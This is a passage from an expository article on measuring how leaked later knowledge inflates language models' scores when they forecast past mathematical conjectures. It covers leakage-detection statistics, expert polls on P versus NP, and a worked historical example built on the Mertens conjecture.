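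Asking a model to ignore what it knows can't show that it would have predicted an outcome, even if its reasoning shows no sign of later knowledge. It is also an unreliable way to compare models. DeepSeek-V3.2 looked much better than GPT-5.1 on the questions from late 2024, but GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions that neither model had seen, scoring 0.21 against 0.23 (lower is better). Choosing prompts, documents or search tools by score has the same problem, because the best-scoring version may be the one that lets in the most later knowledge.

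## Measuring the leakage that remains

Some later knowledge may leak through despite every precaution, so a tester needs to estimate how much it raised the score. A common check is to compare a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff, and treat higher scores on the earlier ones as a sign of leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows why this check is unreliable and tests two better ones. The paper uses forecasting questions and programming problems, so applying its methods to conjectures is a proposal.

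### Why comparing before and after misleads

A model can do better on earlier questions even if it hasn't seen their answers. Suppose its training ended in December 2025. It has probably read nearly all the partial results that preceded a conjecture settled in January 2026, but it lacks most of a year's work on one settled in November 2026. Zhang and Stadie call this effect *recency*. Leakage also raises scores on earlier questions, because the model can remember outcomes only from before its training cutoff.

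A test of five models measured how large the effect of recency alone could be. Every question had resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Relative to human forecasters, four of the five models still had significantly better Brier scores on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check would therefore have wrongly flagged those four models for leakage.

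The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had the most recent cutoff, and its questions covered only about five months. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to those months, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The size of the gap therefore depended mainly on the length of the period the questions covered.

Collecting more questions doesn't solve this. Let m be a model's average Brier score on questions settled before its cutoff, and $m_0$ the score it would have had without leakage. The inflation is $m_0-m$, but the tester observes only m. If leakage doesn't hurt on average, and since a Brier score can't exceed 1, all that follows is

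$$0\le m_0-m\le 1-m$$

Zhang and Stadie prove that, for a measured score of 0.15, every value of the inflation from 0 to 0.85 fits the data equally well. Scores from after the cutoff don't narrow this range, because honest performance may change over time in any way. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a test is free of leakage. The earlier questions may have been harder, with leakage offsetting the added difficulty.

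### Half a leak gives three quarters of the gain

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome fully for its score to improve. Suppose that its honest forecast is h, the outcome is y, and a vague memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from h to y:

$$p=(1-w)h+wy$$

The remaining error is $p-y=(1-w)(h-y)$, so the Brier score is $(1-w)^2(h-y)^2$. Compared with the honest score, it has fallen by

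$$(h-y)^2\left[1-(1-w)^2\right]=(h-y)^2\,w(2-w)$$

For a false conjecture with an honest forecast of 0.6, this gives:

| Fraction w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The formula also implies that leakage helps most when the outcome is surprising. With an honest forecast of 0.9 and a w of 0.3, the Brier score improves from 0.010 to 0.005 if the conjecture is true, and from 0.81 to 0.40 if it is false. A model with leaked knowledge will therefore gain most on refutations that few people expected, which are also the cases where good judgement would be most impressive.

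The formula assumes that the memory favours the right answer, but sometimes it won't. A model asked about the invariant subspace problem as of 2020 might remember Enflo's claimed proof from 2023, which favours the wrong answer. The formula also applies only to Brier scores. Suppose instead that the task is to find a proof, and that the model would succeed with probability $p_0$ without leakage. A probability $w$ of reproducing a memorised proof then adds $w(1-p_0)$ to its success rate, so the gain is proportional to $w$.

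### A jump at the cutoff

Estimating the inflation requires information beyond the scores, such as the cutoff date. Performance without leakage should change gradually over time, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden drop there suggests leakage. Statisticians call this method *regression discontinuity*.

The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it can be too small. The training data may not yet include text about the latest outcomes, which reduces leakage just before the cutoff. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff may also have been practically decided before it, for example if parts of a proof circulated early.

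### A clean comparison model

The other method uses a second model that saw none of the outcomes, usually because its training ended earlier. Its scores show how much harder the later questions are for an honest forecaster. Here is an example with invented Brier scores:

| | Conjectures settled before the newer model's cutoff | Conjectures settled after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
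| Older, clean model | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The newer model's score worsens by 0.06 more than the clean model's, so the estimated inflation is 0.06 and the adjusted score on the earlier conjectures is 0.21. This calculation is called *difference-in-differences*.

The clean model can be worse overall, but the estimate is valid only if the two models' scores would change by the same amount without leakage. A weak model may be unable to use recent information. Its scores then barely change, and the calculation counts the newer model's recency as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie audited Qwen3.5 with GPT-5 as the comparison, they found no significant leakage. With the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimate rose to 0.055.

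### Planting a leak of known size

To test whether such measurements can be trusted, Zhang and Stadie deliberately created a leak. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions. Both copies got the same documents, but with the outcomes removed for one of them. They randomly assigned each of the 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

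With no documents, the two copies scored about the same. The average Brier score improved by about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula with a single value of w predicted this pattern fairly well, but it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions. On those, the model's forecasts moved only about 16% of the way to the outcome, compared with about half on the easier ones.

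The researchers then looked for a jump at the planted cutoff, as a tester who didn't know about the leak would. The jump was 0.052 for the copy with the outcomes and 0.012, which was not significant, for the clean copy. The method found the leak and its date but overstated its effect, since the actual inflation averaged 0.024 per question. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to answer "no" more often. This hurt its scores on later questions and made the jump look bigger. A model that has read mostly about successful proofs could similarly call conjectures true too often.

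Zhang and Stadie also applied the jump test to commercial models. The test closest to mathematics used 1,055 programming problems with known contest dates. Compared with newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did about 9 percentage points better just before their own cutoffs than just after, with no significant jump at the other dates tested. On the forecasting questions, the only significant jump was 0.078, for GPT-5.5. That comparison used saved forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts could not have been affected by leakage.

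### Few conjectures, and many of them related

Neither method works for the conjectures of 1900 or 1980. Their outcomes all came long before the cutoff of any current model, so a jump in 2026 would not measure how well the model has memorized the proof of Mordell's conjecture. A clean comparison model would have to be trained only on text from before the outcomes, and such vintage models are so weak at mathematics that comparing against them would probably overstate the leakage, as it did with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

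Both methods are possible in principle for conjectures settled since about 2025, but few such conjectures exist. The smallest leak that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times the standard error. Suppose that a tester compares a model with a clean twin on 120 conjectures, and that the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 across conjectures. The standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{120}=0.023$, so the smallest detectable leak is 0.064, about the effect of 64 planted documents. Detecting a leak of 0.024 would take about 850 conjectures. Detecting a jump takes even more conjectures, because the test compares two separate groups. With 60 conjectures on each side of the cutoff and the same standard deviation, the smallest detectable jump is 0.13.

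These figures assume that the conjectures are independent, but many are related. The generalised Riemann hypothesis implies the ordinary one and rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, certain exceptional zeros of functions related to the primes. AI systems settled all three questions in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic proved the generalised hypothesis, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) describes OpenAI's eight-page proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. A forecaster who believed the generalised hypothesis would get all three right through one good judgement.

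If n conjectures come in groups of k, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent conjectures. With 120 conjectures in groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, that is 55. The smallest leak detectable with a clean twin rises from 0.064 to 0.095.

Results also arrive in batches, such as OpenAI's October release, which comprised 722 manuscripts according to 新智元. A batch can create a jump without any leakage if it falls just after a model's cutoff and contains unusually hard or easy conjectures. A conjecture with more than one proof should also be counted only once. On 23 November, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP≠VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

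Zhang and Stadie accounted for related questions by *bootstrapping* whole groups. They repeatedly drew random groups from their sample, with replacement, and used the spread of the results as a margin of error. The tester should group conjectures that imply one another or were settled by the same method, and do so before seeing any forecasts. With only a handful of groups, even this margin of error is unreliable.

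### Testing a model's surprise

Another approach tests the model's memory directly, without asking for forecasts. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a tester can measure how surprising the model finds it. If a text takes up N bytes (roughly, N characters) and has probability P, its surprise in *bits per byte* is

$$\frac{-\log_2 P}{N}$$

For example, a 27-byte text with a probability of $2^{-54}$ has a surprise of 2 bits per byte.

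Levine and colleagues calculated this for talkie, their 1930 model, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues made the same calculation for TypewriterLM and other vintage models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise around the vintage models' cutoffs but stayed roughly flat for a modern model.

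An average can hide individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain each event and give its year. The instruction-trained talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of events before its cutoff and almost none after it. On a looser standard that ignored the year, its scores were 53.3% and 0.9%. TypewriterLM's best version scored only 6.2% before its cutoff on the strict standard. Its near-zero score after the cutoff is therefore weaker evidence that it is free of leaks, because a model that can't recall what it was meant to learn may also fail to recall what leaked in.

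Nobody seems to have tried this test for mathematics. One proposal is to collect theorems from before and after T, write a false version of each in the same style and length, and count how often the model assigns the true version a higher probability. An old model may assign a low probability to a theorem just because it uses modern notation, but the notation would lower the false version's probability too.

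The look-alike should differ in a detail that mathematical judgement can't settle. For a freeze at the end of 1965, one pair could be

$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$$

$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=174^5$$

The second equation is false, but its two sides leave the same remainder when divided by 30, so checking the last digit doesn't reveal the error. A model would have to do most of the arithmetic or remember the equation to detect it.

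A clean model should usually prefer the true version for theorems from before T, and about half the time for later ones. If it prefers the true version in 60 or more of 100 later pairs, leakage is likely, since guessing would do that well only about 3% of the time. The tester should also run a modern model on the same pairs, because if that model can't pick out the true versions either, the test isn't sensitive enough. Even if the modern model can, a pass doesn't rule out the vaguer kind of memory that moves a forecast from 0.6 to 0.5.

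### What experts believed at the time

What mathematicians believed at the time is a more demanding baseline than the base rate, since a predictor that only matches their opinion may have learned it from the frozen corpus.

Few such opinions are on record with a date. The best-known exception is a series of polls by the computer scientist William Gasarch on P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. Gasarch (2002) reported the first, and the third appeared in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019), with results from all three:

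| Poll | P≠NP | P=NP | Other answers | P≠NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 126 | 12 | 13 | 91% |
| 2019 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

*Guess Which Way?* (2024) describes the rise in the share answering P≠NP, from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019, as increasing confidence. But among people who chose a side, the share barely changed. The overall share rose because other answers disappeared, mostly "don't know", which 22 people gave in 2002 and only one in 2012. By 2019 Gasarch had also switched from email to an online form, which he suspects discouraged unusual answers. A tester who used the overall shares as baselines would be treating the loss of other answers as a change in belief.

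A share of respondents isn't a probability either. If every respondent thought P≠NP was 80% likely to be true, 100% of them would choose it. The share also depends on who is asked. In 2019, 99% of the respondents Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem chose P≠NP, compared with 87% of the rest. If P≠NP turns out to be false, forecasts of 0.99 and 0.87 would score 0.98 and 0.76, so the tester has to decide in advance whose opinions to use.

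Gasarch asked people who believed P≠NP to imagine that three experts told them the problem had been solved, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 switched to P=NP, because they thought a proof of P≠NP was much further off. In a historical test, the predictor may also infer that someone has settled the conjecture. If 88% of experts believe P≠NP and 19% of those would switch, the baseline for P≠NP once the question is settled is about 71%. Even that may be too high, because several respondents said they would have switched if the three experts in the question hadn't believed P≠NP themselves.

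Nobody can score these opinions yet because P versus NP was still publicly unsolved in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). But some predictions about when it would be resolved have already failed. In 2002, 17 of the 79 people who answered that question directly chose a date before 2020.

The polls also nearly included a question that now has an answer. In 2019 Paul Beame, one of the respondents, said it was plausible that P≠NP but that the *strong exponential time hypothesis* was false. Roughly, this hypothesis says that no method for solving a standard type of logic problem is much faster than trying every possibility. Beame suggested polling people about it and about a weaker version. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the weaker version, so the strong one is also false. Szeider,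 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that the Lean code states the intended result. If Gasarch had asked about these hypotheses in 2019, testers would now have a dated record of expert opinion on a settled question.

*Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* notes that there is little opinion data for problems other than P versus NP. For older conjectures, the tester can collect opinions from papers, letters and lectures from before T, but people who felt strongly were probably more likely to write their views down.

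### What an evaluation should report

Where neither the jump nor a clean model is usable, the tester can still calculate how much leakage it would take to explain the result. If every forecast moved the same fraction w towards its outcome, a measured score of S corresponds to an honest score of $S/(1-w)^2$. The model's lead over a baseline score of B therefore disappears when

$$w=1-\sqrt{S/B}$$

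Suppose a current model told to ignore the outcomes scores 0.15 and the baseline is 0.226, as in the earlier invented example. The break-even w is then 0.19. In the planted-leak experiment, 64 documents moved forecasts about half the way on the easier questions and 16% of the way on the hardest. A famous theorem appears in far more than 64 documents, so leakage could easily account for this model's entire lead over the baseline.

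An evaluation of forecasts about past conjectures should report the following:

1. The number of conjectures, how many are true, how many independent groups they form, and the rule for grouping them.

2. The predictor's Brier score and that of each baseline on the same conjectures, with a margin of error for the difference that allows for the groups.

3. Separate scores for expected and surprising outcomes, and for famous and obscure conjectures. If the predictor's lead comes mainly from famous, surprising refutations, leakage is a likely explanation.

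4. How many conjectures the model recognised, and its score without them.

5. Any estimate of leakage, with the method and its main assumption. An estimate from a well-matched clean model can be added to the Brier score. A jump should be reported separately, because it applies only near the cutoff.

6. The smallest leak that the test could have detected. "No significant leakage" from a test that could detect only 0.095 is compatible with a leak larger than most differences between forecasters.

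7. The break-even w for each baseline that the predictor beat.

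## A full example with the Mertens conjecture at the end of 1980

The Mertens conjecture is a useful case for illustrating the whole procedure, because calculations supported it for almost a century while theoretical results came to suggest it was false. Nobody seems to have run this test, so the reconstruction is a proposal and its forecasts are invented.

The conjecture concerns the *Möbius function* μ(n), which takes only the values 1, −1 and 0. It is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1 because 6 = 2 × 3, and μ(8) = 0 because 4 divides 8. The number 1 has no prime factors, so μ(1) = 1. The running total is

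$$M(x)=\sum_{n\le x}\mu(n)$$

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ(n) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M(n) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| √n | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 2.65 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 3.16 |

The conjecture is that |M(x)| < √x for every x above 1. Between n = 2 and n = 10, |M(n)| comes closest to √n at n = 5, where |M(n)| is 2 and √n is 2.24. The freeze date is 31 December 1980. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele later disproved the conjecture, so y is 0.

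### The evidence in favour

In July 1885 the Dutch mathematician Thomas Stieltjes wrote to Charles Hermite that he could prove that M(x)/√x always stays between two fixed limits, and added that these were probably +1 and −1. Two days later Hermite presented a note to the French Academy of Sciences in which Stieltjes claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Stieltjes never published a proof of either claim. According to te Riele, the editors of Stieltjes's collected works found a table of about 1,400 values of M among his papers and concluded that his claim had apparently rested on it.

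Mertens published the conjecture in 1897, with a 50-page table of values up to 10,000, and called it "very probable". Robert von Sterneck then calculated selected values up to 5 million. In 1913 he proposed a bound half as large, √x/2 for x above 200, and called it an "extremely probable number-theoretic law".

Wolfgang Jurkat showed in 1960 that von Sterneck's limit must fail somewhere, and in 1963 Gerhard Neubauer found examples near 7.77 billion. By 1979 Henri Cohen and François Dress had calculated every value of M(n) up to n = 7.8 billion. According to Odlyzko and te Riele, they found that M(n) first exceeds √n/2 at n = 7,725,030,629, where it is 43,947, less than 1 above the limit. Nobody had found a violation of Mertens's own limit, but a forecaster in 1980 knew that a similar limit had held for more than 7 billion numbers and then failed.

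The conjecture also attracted interest because it implies the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function ζ(s), which that hypothesis concerns, satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\zeta(s)}=s\int_1^\infty\frac{M(x)}{x^{s+1}}\,dx$$

when the real part of s is above 1. If |M(x)| stays below √x, the integral is finite whenever the real part is above 1/2. Then 1/ζ(s) is finite there too, so ζ(s) can't be zero, which is what the Riemann hypothesis says. The implication doesn't make the Mertens conjecture any more likely. It only means that a coherent forecaster can't give the Mertens conjecture a higher probability than the Riemann hypothesis.

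### Ingham's argument against it

The main reason for doubt came from Ingham (1942), in *On Two Conjectures in the Theory of Numbers*. Mathematicians already knew that M(x)/√x has no upper or lower limit if the Riemann hypothesis is false or if the zeta function has a repeated zero. Ingham therefore considered the remaining case, in which every relevant zero has the form 1/2 + iγ and none repeats. The positive values of γ begin 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01. Writing y for the natural logarithm of x gives, roughly,

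$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{x}}\approx\sum_{\gamma>0}A_\gamma\cos(\gamma y-\psi_\gamma)$$

This is a sum of waves, one for each γ. The number γ sets how fast the wave oscillates, $\psi_\gamma$ sets where its peaks fall, and $A_\gamma$ is its height. The first two waves have heights of about 0.18 and 0.08. Ingham proved that the heights of all the waves add up to infinity. If enough of them peak at nearly the same y, M(x)/√x will exceed 1, or any other limit.

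Whether waves can peak together depends on their frequencies. In cos y − cos 2y, for example, cos y peaks only when y is a multiple of 2π, where −cos 2y is at its lowest. The sum therefore never reaches 2, and its maximum is 1.125. The peaks can't meet because one frequency is twice the other. If we replace the frequency 2 with √2, no such relation exists, and the sum comes as close to 2 as we like. Leopold Kronecker's theorem extends this to any finite number of waves whose frequencies satisfy no whole-number relation such as $\gamma_3+\gamma_8-\gamma_{20}=0$.

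The infinite sum is hard to handle directly, so Ingham used a weighted average of M(x)/√x that involves only finitely many waves. If the average exceeds 1 somewhere, M(x)/√x must exceed 1 somewhere too. He concluded that the conjecture could be true only if infinitely many whole-number relations connect the values of γ.

Nobody had a reason to expect such relations. In 1971 Paul Bateman and colleagues showed that the conjecture would require infinitely many of them, even with coefficients limited to 0, ±1 and at most one ±2. They searched among the first few zeros and found none. But a limited search couldn't rule out relations among later zeros, so the conjecture remained open. In 1972 Emil Grosswald reduced the problem to a finite search by showing that the conjecture requires a relation among the first 75 values of γ with coefficients between −13 and 13. That left about $10^{107}$ possibilities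 to check.

### Why billions of cases prove little

The waves depend on the logarithm of x, which is only 22.8 when x is 7.8 billion. The slowest wave completes a cycle each time this logarithm grows by 0.44, so all the calculations up to 1980 covered about 51 of its cycles. Calculating ten times as many values would have added only five more.

By contrast, getting many waves to peak together can take an enormous y. In *Computations concerning the conjecture of Mertens*, te Riele (1978) calculated that the sum needs at least 54 waves to reach 1, even if they are the tallest and peak exactly together. Odlyzko and te Riele later considered the 70 tallest of the first 400, whose heights add up to 1.08. If each has to be within a twentieth of a cycle of its peak, the chance is about one in ten per wave, so they expected to need a y of about $10^{70}$. A forecaster in 1980 could have made the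 same estimate. The estimate is rough because other waves also contribute, but it shows that a violation could easily lie far beyond any feasible calculation.

A forecaster might also have treated the nonzero values of μ(n) as coin tosses. About 61% of whole numbers have a nonzero value, so |M(x)| would typically be about 0.78√x and would exceed √x about a fifth of the time. In 1968 I. J. Good and Robert Churchhouse used a random model to conjecture that |M(x)|/√x grows without limit. But the calculated values are much smaller than coin tosses would give, which could suggest that some unknown rule keeps M(x) small.

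Ingham's waves explain the small values without such a rule, because the waves usually cancel. Odlyzko and te Riele use the heights of the waves to estimate the typical size of M(x)/√x at about 0.17. But nothing known prevents the waves from occasionally peaking together. The data up to 7.8 billion are therefore consistent with the conjecture being either true or false, and should have changed a forecaster's probability very little.

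### Precedents and expert opinion

Ingham applied the same argument to a conjecture associated with George Pólya, which says that for every x from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. Pólya had checked it up to 1,500 in 1919, and by 1940 others had checked it up to 20,000. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove used Ingham's method to disprove it, and in 1960 Sherman Lehman found a counterexample near 906 million.

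An older precedent concerned the number of primes up to x. It was below a standard estimate, li(x), in every calculation, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that this isn't always so. Ingham compared his method to Littlewood's. The two precedents didn't settle the Mertens conjecture, but they showed that a conjecture in this part of number theory could be false despite a long run of favourable calculations.

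By the late 1970s, several people had used Ingham's method to find out how large M(x)/√x must become. A value above 1 or below −1 would disprove the conjecture.

| Result | Exceeds or comes arbitrarily close to | Falls below or comes arbitrarily close to |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Spira, 1968 | 0.536 | −0.603 |
| Jurkat and Alexander Peyerimhoff, 1976 | 0.779 | −0.638 |
| te Riele, 1978 | 0.860 | −0.843 |

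Jurkat and Peyerimhoff used a programmable desk calculator, while te Riele used several hundred hours on a large computer. In the abstract of the 1978 preprint, te Riele wrote that "it is generally believed that this conjecture is false", but added that no one could yet disprove it, even with the fastest computers of the day. He thought 0.9 might still be attainable.

This is much better evidence of opinion in 1980 than anything written after the disproof. Views had also changed by then. Te Riele quotes a 1927 obituary of Mertens by Philipp Furtwängler, who apparently believed the conjecture. He dates the first serious doubts to Ingham's paper. At the end of 1980, a probability well below 0.5 was therefore reasonable, but nobody had grounds for certainty.

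### How the disproof worked

Odlyzko and te Riele needed a value of y at which about 70 chosen waves would all be near their peaks. This means finding a y and whole numbers $m_j$ that make every

$$\gamma_j y-\psi_j-2\pi m_j$$

small. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published an algorithm that made this possible. A *lattice* is the set of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. The algorithm replaces these with shorter vectors that generate the same lattice.

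Odlyzko and te Riele built a lattice in which each vector corresponds to a choice of y and all the $m_j$. The vector's coordinates measure how far each wave is from its peak, with more weight on taller waves. A vector with small coordinates gives a y at which the peaks nearly coincide.

They calculated the first 2,000 values of γ to more than 100 decimal places, which took about 40 hours on a computer in Amsterdam. They then searched for suitable values of y for another 10 hours on a CRAY-1 in New Jersey and found 21 candidates. The weighted average was above 1.06 for one candidate and below −1.009 for another, and either result was enough to disprove the conjecture.

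They did not find a specific x that breaks the limit. In *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, Kim and Nguyen (2025) showed that the smallest such x is below $e^{1.96 \times 10^{19}}$. Calculations still appear to support the conjecture today. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) reports that, after the first few dozen numbers, |M(x)| stays within 0.571√x up to 10¹⁶.

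The disproof took less computer time than te Riele's earlier attempt, and the CRAY-1 had been available since 1976, but the algorithm did not exist yet in 1980. According to Kim and Nguyen, every known disproof relies on this kind of lattice method. A computation budget of 50 hours on a CRAY-1 therefore doesn't put the answer inside $K_b(T)$, unless the tester also lets the predictor use a method from 1982.

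### The status record

| Entry | Happened | Could be known |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed proof of fixed limits, by Stieltjes | 1885 | 1905, in his published letters |
| First statement in print, by Mertens | 1897 | 1897 |
| Stronger conjecture, by von Sterneck | 1913 | 1913 |
| Argument against, by Ingham | 1941 | 1942 |
| Refutation of the stronger conjecture, by Jurkat | 1960 | 1961 |
| Partial result, by te Riele: at least 0.860 | 1978 | December 1978 |
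| Resolution, by Odlyzko and te Riele | October 1983 | September 1984 at the latest |
| Publication in a journal, used here as the date of acceptance | 1985 | 1985 |

The first date for the resolution is 18 October 1983, when te Riele announced the result to Odlyzko in a private electronic letter. The second is the date on their institute report. The tester doesn't need to settle exactly when the news spread, because the freeze is almost three years before the letter.

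Stieltjes's claim needs a separate note telling the predictor that he made it and that no proof had appeared by 1980. Some mathematicians knew of the claim long before 1905, and Jacques Hadamard deferred to it in his 1896 paper proving the prime number theorem.

### What the predictor may read

The 1985 disproof has an excellent bibliography, but a tester who chose from it would be relying on people who knew the answer. The reference list of te Riele's 1978 preprint is safer, because nobody had settled the question when he compiled it. It has only eight items, though, and Ingham's paper isn't one of them. The tester should therefore add what the review journals had listed on M(x) by the end of 1980. A short reading list from that search might be:

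| Document | Public by | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens's paper | 1897 | The conjecture and the first table |
| Stieltjes's letters | 1905 | A claimed proof |
| von Sterneck's congress paper | 1913 | Larger calculations and the stronger conjecture |
| Ingham's paper | 1942 | The main argument against |
| Titchmarsh's book on the zeta function, first edition | 1951 | The background theory |
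| Haselgrove's paper | 1958 | The refutation of Pólya's conjecture |
| Neubauer's paper | 1963 | Counterexamples to von Sterneck's limit |
| Good and Churchhouse's paper | 1968 | The random model |
| Bateman and colleagues' paper | 1971 | The search for relations |
| Jurkat and Peyerimhoff's paper | 1976 | A method for making waves peak together |
| te Riele's preprint | December 1978 | The best result so far and expert opinion |
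| Cohen's article | 1979 | Every value up to 7.8 billion |

All 12 works also appear in the bibliography of the disproof, in the same or a later version, so this list isn't free of hindsight either. In a real test, someone who doesn't know the outcome would choose the works.

One more paper shows why the tester should judge documents by date. In 1970 Bahman Saffari published a note called "Sur la fausseté de la conjecture de Mertens" ("On the falsity of the Mertens conjecture"). Odlyzko and te Riele list it among the works that reduced a disproof to a finite check. The note belongs in the frozen corpus because it predates the freeze and is evidence of what people in the field thought, though a tester checking for leaks might delete it because of its title.

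The rejected documents include two later works that would be convenient sources. János Pintz published *An effective disproof of the Mertens conjecture* in 1987, and *Linear relations of zeroes of the zeta-function* (2012) restates Ingham's and Grosswald's arguments in modern form. The list also includes a high-precision arithmetic program that Richard Brent published in 1978 and that Odlyzko and te Riele used in both parts of their calculation.

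| Rejected document | Reason |
|---|---|
| Odlyzko and te Riele's article and te Riele's historical notes, both 1985 | They state the answer, although the tester can use them to find older sources |
| Titchmarsh's book, second edition, 1986 | It cites the disproof |
| Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász's algorithm, 1982 | It came after the freeze and made the disproof possible |
| Brent's program, 1978 | It is old enough, but the only reason to select it is that the disproof used it |
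| *An effective disproof of the Mertens conjecture*, 1987 | The title gives the answer |
| *Linear relations of zeroes of the zeta-function*, 2012 | It explains an old argument with later knowledge |

Unlike the other rejected works, Brent's program was public by 1980, so it stays in the full corpus, where a predictor can find it by searching. It is left off the list of a dozen recommended works because including it would suggest that very precise arithmetic turned out to matter, and therefore that someone had refuted the conjecture by computer.

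### Wording the question

Mathematicians in 1980 already wrote μ(n) and M(x), and they already called the statement Mertens's conjecture, so the notation and the name reveal nothing new. The tester should still use a neutral label if the other questions have one. A suitable version is:

> Statement 17. Let μ(1) = 1. For n above 1, let μ(n) be 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise, let μ(n) be 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) over all whole numbers n from 1 up to x. The assertion is that |M(x)| < √x for every real x > 1. Is it true, false, or none of these?

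A version based on current reference works might be:

> The Mertens conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, which is now a theorem. It holds for every x up to 10¹⁶. Does it have a counterexample below $e^{y}$, where y = 1.96 × 10¹⁹?

| Phrase in the modern version | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| "would have implied" | That the conjecture is false |
| "now a theorem" | That the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in 1980 |
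| "up to 10¹⁶" | The results of later calculations |
| "below $e^{y}$, where y = 1.96 × 10¹⁹" | That someone has proved a limit on where the first counterexample lies |

Two of these leaks point towards the wrong answer. The extra calculations make the conjecture look more likely to be true, and the Riemann hypothesis, if true, rules out one way for it to fail. If a forecaster gives the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and the Mertens conjecture 0.2, learning that the Riemann hypothesis is true should raise the probability of the Mertens conjecture to 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This leak is likely because new texts, such as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, already describe the hypothesis as solved.

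The version in Stieltjes's letter isn't suitable for scoring. He claimed only that M(x)/√x stays between some fixed limits, and the disproof doesn't rule that out. As of August 2026, nobody even knew whether |M(x)| ≤ 2√x always holds, according to *Oscillation of partial sums of the Möbius function* (2026).

### Choosing a predictor

No strong model has training data that stops in 1980, and a current model's training data almost certainly includes the answer. The best available predictor may be a mathematician from another field who doesn't know how the conjecture was resolved.

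If the tester does use a current model, they can roughly check whether its answer depends on later knowledge by removing part of the reading list. In one run the model gets all 12 documents. In another it gets only those by Mertens, Stieltjes and von Sterneck, with the freeze moved to the end of 1913. Almost all the evidence then supports the conjecture, so if the model still gives it a probability of 0.05, that answer probably reflects the disproof in its training data. A higher probability doesn't show that the model lacks this information, because it may just be producing the answer that the setup calls for.

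### Three forecasts and their scores

Suppose three forecasters each give a probability that the conjecture is true. The first relies on the calculations and says 0.8. The second can't decide between the calculations and Ingham's argument and says 0.5. The third trusts Ingham and says 0.2. Because y is 0, each score is the square of the forecast.

| Forecast that the conjecture is true | Brier score |
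|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 |

The third forecaster did best here, but that doesn't show skill. Someone who says 0.2 about every conjecture, without reading anything, would get the same score of 0.04. Someone who copied the general opinion from te Riele's abstract and said 0.1 would get 0.01. A current model could also give 0.2 because a partial memory of the disproof lowered its forecast from 0.3.

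Luck affects even an honest forecaster's score. Suppose that 0.2 was the best possible estimate in 1980. Then one in five such conjectures would turn out to be true, and in those cases the scores of the first and third forecasters would be reversed. Over many cases like this one, a forecaster who always said 0.2 would average a score of 0.16, and one who always said 0.5 would average 0.25. The difference varies so much from case to case that the tester would need about 56 independent conjectures for an 80% chance of detecting it.

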